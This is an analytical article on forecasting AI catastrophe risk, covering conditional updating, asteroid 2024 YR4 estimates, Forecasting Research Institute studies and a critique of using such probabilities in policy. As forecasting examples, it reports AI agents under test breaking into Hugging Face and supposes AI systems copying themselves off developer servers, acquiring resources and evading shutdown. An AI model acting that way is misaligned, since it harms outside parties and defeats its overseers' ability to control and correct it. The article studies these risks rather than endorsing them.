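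He takes a less obvious example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, which would raise their chance of dying to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, but the passenger can predict that they will probably become more worried about dying, even though they think it is unlikely.

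Someone who thinks that very powerful AI will probably arrive, and that people will probably survive it, should expect to become more worried as progress continues, then less worried if the systems turn out to be manageable. The first increase can't be large, because they already thought the AI would probably arrive. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, learning for certain that it will arrive raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 8%. If someone jumps from 5% to 50% at that point, either they have learned something else as well or the 5% was too low.

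The passenger also can't find out early how big the waterfall is, but AI researchers can look for early signs of whether advanced systems will be controllable. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should mostly expect those signs to be reassuring. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he expected that.

Forecasts with a deadline tend to drift downwards because less time remains for the event to happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% every year until the end of 2050. At the end of 2026, the total for the remaining 24 years is 21.4%. If 2027 passes safely, it drops to 20.6%. The estimate doesn't change on average, because the 99% chance of this small fall balances the 1% chance of a jump to 100%. But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will survive to record the jump, so any record people can look back on will show only the falls. A forecaster's estimate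 that has drifted down for years was therefore not necessarily too high at the start.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city-sized area, and for a few weeks it had a noticeable chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The February 2025 figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

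| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | about 0.1% | – |
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | none in 2032 | about 4% |
| After February 2026 | none for 100 years | none in 2032 |

The European Space Agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8%. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), the rise and fall followed a well-understood pattern. The final notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) confirms the 3.1% peak and gives the last estimate as 1 chance in 26,000. There was a similar scare over an earlier asteroid, Apophis, whose impact probability reached almost 3% towards the end of 2004, according to *Astrometric follow-up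 of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026).

A simplified example explains the pattern. The asteroid could be anywhere along a strip 1,000 Earth diameters long when it crosses the Earth's path, with every position equally likely, so the chance of a collision is 0.1%. New observations then shorten the strip to 32 Earth diameters. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.1%. But there was only a 3.2% chance that the Earth would still be inside, which is the most the 1/x limit allows. Most asteroids that start at 0.1% therefore never come close to 3%, and hardly anyone hears of them. Of those that do reach it, about one in 32 should hit.

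NASA's estimate rose from 2.3% to 3.1% and then fell, so it would have been wrong to expect the rise to continue. But someone who expected the fall would have had no reason to disagree with NASA, because an estimate of 3.1% already implies a 97% chance that the estimate will eventually fall to zero.

In January 2026, *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) still gave the asteroid a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements that ruled this out, and makes it possible to reproduce the earlier estimate. Before those measurements, astronomers knew one coordinate of the asteroid's future position with a standard error of 23,000 km. The values that would lead to a lunar impact formed a band 2,630 km wide, about 0.4 standard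 errors from the best estimate. About 4% of the area under a bell curve falls in that band.

In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope cut the standard error to 720 km. If the new best estimate had fallen in the middle of the band, the chance of an impact would have risen to about 93%. It fell about 28 standard errors outside the band, and de Wit and colleagues now expect the asteroid to pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. This doesn't make the 4% estimate a mistake. Before these observations, astronomers could have said roughly how likely each possible result was and how it would change their estimate.

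### Writing conditional forecasts down

AI forecasters can choose an event that other people could check, set a deadline, and record how likely the event is to happen by then. They can also record the probability they would give to AI catastrophe if the event happened, and the probability they would give if it didn't. They have to judge these numbers themselves, since they can't calculate them as astronomers can from an orbit.

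For example, the event might be that by the end of 2027 an AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there for a week. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance, and would put catastrophe at 11% if it happened and 3.5% if it didn't. Their estimate today should be

20% × 11% + 80% × 3.5% = 5%

If the forecaster has been telling people 2%, their estimates are inconsistent, because 20% × 11% alone comes to 2.2%. They can lower the 20%, lower the 11% or raise the 2%, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which. The list should also include reassuring events, such as researchers reliably finding hidden goals that another team had deliberately trained into a model, so that the forecaster considers what would make them less worried as well as more.

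Even professional forecasters can get these numbers wrong. Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended AI risk forecasts against Narayanan and Kapoor partly with an example of two people who disagree. A sceptic puts the chance of AI existential catastrophe at about one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack made possible by AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises to one in a thousand and the worried person's rises to 10.2%.

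The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. Even if the whole of their one-in-a-million risk lay in futures where the attack happens, their credence afterwards could be at most

one in a million ÷ 1% = one in 10,000

A sceptic who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can rise to at most one in 10,000 if it happens, so Hickman's figure of one in a thousand is ten times too high. She also calls the move from one in a million to one in a thousand a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold one. To end at one in a thousand, the sceptic would have had to start at one in 100,000 or higher, or give the attack a chance of 0.1% or lower. The worried person's numbers are consistent, provided their estimate would drop to 9.2% if no attack came.

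Hickman's broader point, that the two updates show what each person had expected, is still mostly right after the correction. A surprising event can justify a large update, but it doesn't always. If the sceptic thought such an attack was equally likely whether or not AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, the blackout should astonish them but leave their estimate at one in a million.

### When AI agents broke into Hugging Face

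In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. How much an event like this should raise a forecaster's probability of catastrophe depends on what that forecaster expected beforehand. The table gives invented numbers for three people who had each considered the chance of a break-in like this during 2026.

| Forecaster | Credence in catastrophe before | Chance of a break-in if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a break-in if it isn't | Credence after the break-in | Credence if 2026 had passed without one |
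|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 80% | 65% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Surprised sceptic | 1% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Unsurprised sceptic | 1% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |

The surprised sceptic's odds rise fivefold, while the worried forecaster's rise by less than a quarter because they had expected something like the break-in and their estimate already included most of its effect. The unsurprised sceptic's odds don't change, because they see the break-in as an ordinary security failure that would happen whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Someone who had expected the first serious break-in to do far more damage might become less worried.

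All of these reactions are consistent, which makes it easy to cheat. After the event, a sceptic who should have changed their estimate can claim to have expected it all along, and a worried person can claim that it proves them right, although they would have been nearly as worried without it. Only a forecast written down before July can show what each of them expected. It should describe the event broadly, for instance as "AI agents break into an outside company", because the exact company and date were improbable on anybody's view and so favour neither side.

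Published estimates from before and after July are poor evidence of whether that month's events changed anyone's estimate. The latest figures from Soares and Hinton are lower than their earlier ones, but this doesn't show that the break-in reassured them, since neither man was clearly estimating the same thing both times. Hubinger gave his estimate in September, and nobody can tell whether the events of July changed it without knowing what estimate he would have given in June for the same outcome.

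### Moods and old mistakes

Carlsmith warns against applying these rules too strictly to real people, including himself, because his estimate goes up and down with his mood even when he has learned nothing new.

There is a limit to how much a consistent forecaster should expect their credence to move. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that when a person updates correctly, their movement equals, on average, the reduction in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in their credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Someone at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If their credence goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times, each of the 20 changes adds 0.1², or 0.01, for a total movement of 0.20. That is more than the 0.16 expected, on average, of someone who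 starts at 20% and learns the whole truth, yet they are exactly as uncertain as when they began. By the 1/x limit, each rise has a chance of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of ten round trips is below 0.5%.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains how to turn the equality into a statistical test. Researchers collect many people's changing estimates, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement, and check whether the average difference is zero. One forecaster's record usually isn't enough to show that they update incorrectly, since real evidence can also push a credence back and forth by chance.

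The simple theory leaves out another possible explanation for moods. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only some of the relevant evidence in mind at once, and that they think of different parts of it on different days. If so, a forecaster would probably do better to record estimates over several weeks and report roughly their average than to report how they feel on the day someone asks.

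Carlsmith's other reservation is that people don't have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might later learn or think. If people are pressed for the probability of an absurd event, such as a potato becoming president, and revise their answer a moment later, they are replacing one made-up number with a better made-up number, not responding to astonishing evidence.

The same can happen with serious estimates. Suppose someone who puts the risk at one in five million sees AI systems do something alarming and now feels that it is 20%. Under their old estimate, they had at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%. Carlsmith thinks it would usually be a mistake to stay low just to be consistent, because the old estimate may simply have been far too low. He suspects the same of his own 5% estimate. He more than doubled it soon after publishing it, though he should have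 given such a change less than a 50% chance, and he isn't sure he had learned enough in between to justify it.

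## What happened when forecasters were shown the arguments

Most of the forecasters in the last few examples were invented, but the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is a researcher, has run two studies with real ones. In each study, people with very different estimates of AI risk spent weeks or months trying to persuade one another, and the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they began.

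### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters made and discussed predictions in four stages. About half were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. They competed in teams for cash prizes, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast accurately.

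Accuracy is easy to reward when the answer is known within a year or two. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, calls for rigorous accountability on short-term questions, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For distant questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of capable forecasters will say. A superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.4%, but thinks the typical expert will say 3%, has an incentive to answer 3% when asked about the experts. The hope is that predicting a careful group's answer requires careful thought about the question. But the method can't show which group is right, and if everyone makes the same mistake, it rewards people for expecting that mistake.

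The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but the difference was much larger for AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of discussion.

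Some readers blamed the tournament rather than the arguments. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb it. One participant complained that none of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning, but admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped. Another said that discussion within teams dwindled over the months.

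### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants, whom the researchers expected to give more than 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

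This selection explains why the gap between the groups was far larger than in the tournament. It also made the sceptics unusually hard to persuade, because they had already taken part in one tournament designed to persuade people, and anyone whose estimate it had raised above 1% was ineligible.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An outcome counted only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A permanent loss of control to AI wouldn't count if enough people and economic activity survived, although many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe.

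The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

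| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

After seeing the arguments, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell to 0.75 times their earlier level. The sceptics' mean, however, moved away from the concerned group's. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

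Events outside the study explain part of even this movement. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians had started talking about regulation. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried gave the political response as their reason, including one who dropped from 60% to 30%. One cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, which could have come from the debate. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, so this person may not have been any less worried. The sixth gave no reason. The study had 22 participants and no comparison group that skipped the debate, so nobody can tell how much of the change the arguments themselves caused.

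The strict definition of catastrophe accounts for only part of the gap. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which doesn't require it to kill the last survivors. The median sceptic gave this a probability of 1%, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%.

### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that could change people's estimates. Most had a deadline of 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened.

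The researchers worked out the remaining number, the estimate if the event didn't happen, by requiring the average to equal today's estimate. For example, a concerned participant with the alias Riley put existential catastrophe at 30%. One possible event was that at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates by 2030. Riley thought this was 20% likely and would then drop to 15%. If it doesn't happen, Riley's estimate must be

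(30% − 20% × 15%) / 80% ≈ 34%

The table gives the medians for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Their risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
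| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
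| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

#### Value of information

An event that would transform someone's estimate isn't much use as a test if it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a person should expect the answer to move them. It is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If new information moves someone from p to q, and q is right, the average improvement in their score is

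D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With H for the catastrophe and E for the event, the value of information is the average of the two possible improvements:

P(E) × D(P(H|E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H|not E), P(H))

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, thinks an event is 35% likely, and would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the two improvements are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their weighted average is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person, so knowing whether the event happens is worth about 2% as much. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

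For the typical participant in each group, even the most informative question was worth only 5% to 10% of the oracle. Several popular topics, including faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, were worth nothing to the median person on either side. The wording of the questions may explain some of these low values. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but four published examples of this wouldn't have changed the median person's forecast, and one participant said such examples aren't very difficult to produce.

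#### Whom would they listen to?

The most informative question for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people trust authorities who resemble them. They think the participants mainly reasoned that if people they trust change their minds, there must be good new evidence.

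The comparison is less fair than it looks, because one question is about estimates rising and the other is about estimates falling. Superforecasters who went up to 5% would still be well below most of the concerned group, and alignment researchers who halved their estimates would be moving towards what the sceptics already believed, so neither change should greatly surprise the other side. A fairer test would also ask the concerned group how they would react if superforecasters became even less worried, and the sceptics how they would react if alignment researchers became more worried. Distrust certainly played a part, since one sceptic said that alignment researchers think too differently for a change in their views to matter much.

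#### Would any answer bring them together?

The most promising question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs some version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most.

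In the pair that the researchers use as typical, a sceptic called Blake was at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Combining these into 22%, as the researchers did, makes the average future gap about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. (They report a reduction of about 5%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

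Neither Yael nor Blake expects their own estimate to move on average, so the gap between them can be expected to shrink only because they disagree about the probability of the METR finding. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, but if Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. Blake's estimate barely depends on whether METR reports the finding, so almost all of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that Yael is overestimating its probability.

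The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found these abilities. That is still well below 10%, the highest estimate consistent with starting at 0.1% and giving the finding a 1% chance. The sceptics evidently thought that AI could have all of these abilities without causing an existential catastrophe. The concerned group was divided. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught it.

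None of these conditional forecasts is very firm. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes considering the possibility of two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. When they spent an hour on it, their median was 17%, below their original estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Many also said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three participants lowered theirs during the study and cited the political response, which is a similar reason. People may therefore be poor at predicting what will change their minds.

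### Explaining the gap that remained

Alexander's explanation, that people hadn't had time to take in the arguments, looks weaker after 2023, when participants spent eighty hours on one question. In a final survey, they listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the other side mostly matched what that side wrote for itself. The concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics could explain why aligning an AI system might be difficult and why companies might be careless.

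A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary points out that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The two ways of multiplying six steps showed that this choice of framing can change the answer enormously, so the sceptics may have understood most of the individual arguments and still missed how together they led to an estimate of 25%. Summarising a view is also easier than appreciating why others find it convincing, and the researchers accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

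#### A disagreement about dates

The groups agreed more on questions that covered a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would, within the next thousand years, cause human extinction, halve the population, or make people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

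| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that a few important tasks might need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely even if someone built it.

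This makes the sceptics sound less dismissive than 0.12% does. Several of them said that even a 1% risk would be alarmingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of losing most of humanity differently from a 25% chance. But the apparent agreement depends on combining very different outcomes. When asked separately about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the two groups gave medians of 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. A thousand-year forecast is also even less credible as a measurement than one for 2100.

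#### Stubbornness, good judgment or worldview?

At the end of the study, the concerned group's median odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. Both groups already knew many of the arguments when they arrived, so the before-and-after figures can't show how much of this difference comes from different starting points and how much from different views of the arguments' strength.

Rosenberg and colleagues think deeper differences in worldview partly explain the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, and were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim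 was that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans will live safely alongside something much more intelligent.

A commenter on the institute's summary objects that the concerned group may trust long arguments only when the subject is AI. If so, "worldview" may be too generous a word, because they could be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replies that they have little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record. Researchers could test the objection by giving the same people long theoretical arguments about unrelated subjects, preferably ones with known answers. People who trust such arguments on every subject have a general approach to evidence, and researchers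 could see whether it works by checking how often they were right.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, which helps locate the source of a disagreement more precisely. Moral differences shouldn't have mattered much in the 2023 study, because forecasters were asked for probabilities, not for what anyone should do about them. Definitions mattered somewhat, as the person who switched from catastrophe to takeover illustrates. Most of the gap seems to come from causal premises about whether capable systems will develop dangerous goals and whether people will stop them in time.

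Stubbornness is hard to rule out, but little in the study needs it as an explanation. The sceptics did more work than the other side and named observations that would raise their estimates tenfold. Scientists who volunteer for this kind of project also commonly keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's reasons to consider.

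The sceptics' behaviour best fits the interpretation that they were right to resist the arguments, since they consistently asked for demonstrations instead of theory. Their 0.12% estimate could still be too low, because the same standard would have led them to keep an overconfident starting estimate as readily as a sound one.

### Both groups underestimated AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members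 of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

One of the largest errors was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer on this question, but the two groups tied overall, so the results give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The results also don't support a general rule that forecasters expect too little change, because they expected too much in climate technology.

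Whether forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk of AI catastrophe depends on why their risk estimates were low. The 2023 sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If all of their 0.12% risk came from futures in which it does, certainty about its arrival would raise the estimate only to about 0.13% (0.12% / 90%). The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would want to harm people or could kill everyone, and faster progress on mathematics problems isn't direct evidence on either question.

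The pace of AI development matters more for sceptics whose low estimates depended on slow progress. One said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The sceptics gave AI a 12% chance of causing a terrible outcome between 2100 and 2200, on top of 7.6% before 2100. If the developments they expected in the 22nd century come before 2100, much of that 12% should shift to before 2100 too, unless their reasons for expecting the harm depended on the date.

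Faster progress could reassure some people. Participants in the 2023 study considered "transformative" growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability for this was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' forecasts. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would worry less thought that people could get so much useful work out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

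## Whether such probabilities are good enough for policy

Governments can't wait for worried and sceptical forecasters to agree before deciding whether to restrict AI development, because leaving it alone is also a decision. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think governments should make that decision without relying on anyone's probability of AI extinction. They made the fullest case for this view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

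### The 2024 case

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. The two researchers think people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI because probabilities usually come from a dependable method, so even a guess looks authoritative when it is stated as a percentage.

A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly the right one, and that this is a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is still accurate enough for selling insurance. Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which no country had ever left, could be treated as one more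 failed negotiation or one more withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction far more unusual than that. They say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to wreck civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate how often a large one should happen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, plus a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's farming. Together these give a probability of catastrophe. The method works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical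 event. The closest equivalent for AI uses guesses about the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find those guesses much less reliable than the asteroid data, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to use their own judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

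A good track record can sometimes make up for a missing explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to a very different kind, such as AI extinction. For example, they wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They think a government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify has to justify the ban to the people who would have benefited from those models, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

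They object only to using the estimates in public policy. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they think forecasts of AI extinction may be useful to companies. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want each forecast to come with a clear account of its evidence and method. They think policymakers can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because people can check them. Better evidence could one day make the extinction estimates usable too, though they don't expect it.

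### Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose forecaster A puts AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor say that A's track record is no reason to prefer A's estimate. A might be slightly better than B on everyday questions but overestimate every rare danger by a factor of thousands, and those overestimates would barely worsen A's scores.

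Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They find that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), each would have to make about a trillion. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

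These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. It's like comparing two students who sat different exams: most of the difference in their scores comes from which questions they happened to get. G's bad habit affects only one question in a hundred, and the luck of the other 99 hides it. (Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out constant factors. Including them raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion, so in their set-up the task is even harder than they say.)

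Forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out. Let ε be G's minimum of 1%, and let p be the true probability of an event below that minimum. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). Averaged over both outcomes and over all values of p from 0 to ε, F gains ε/4 per question, and the variance of that gain is also about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of all questions are of this kind, so after N questions

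F's expected lead = Nε²/4

standard deviation of the lead = ε√N/2

F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is z = 1.645 standard deviations, which happens when

N = 4z²/ε²

For a minimum of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. The formula assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is slightly optimistic because only about five of the rare events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000.

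| What F and G forecast | Questions needed, logarithmic score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same events, all probabilities | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |

(F would probably also be ahead after only ten of these rare events, because probably none of them would have happened. But so would someone who recklessly said 0% every time, so an early lead proves very little.)

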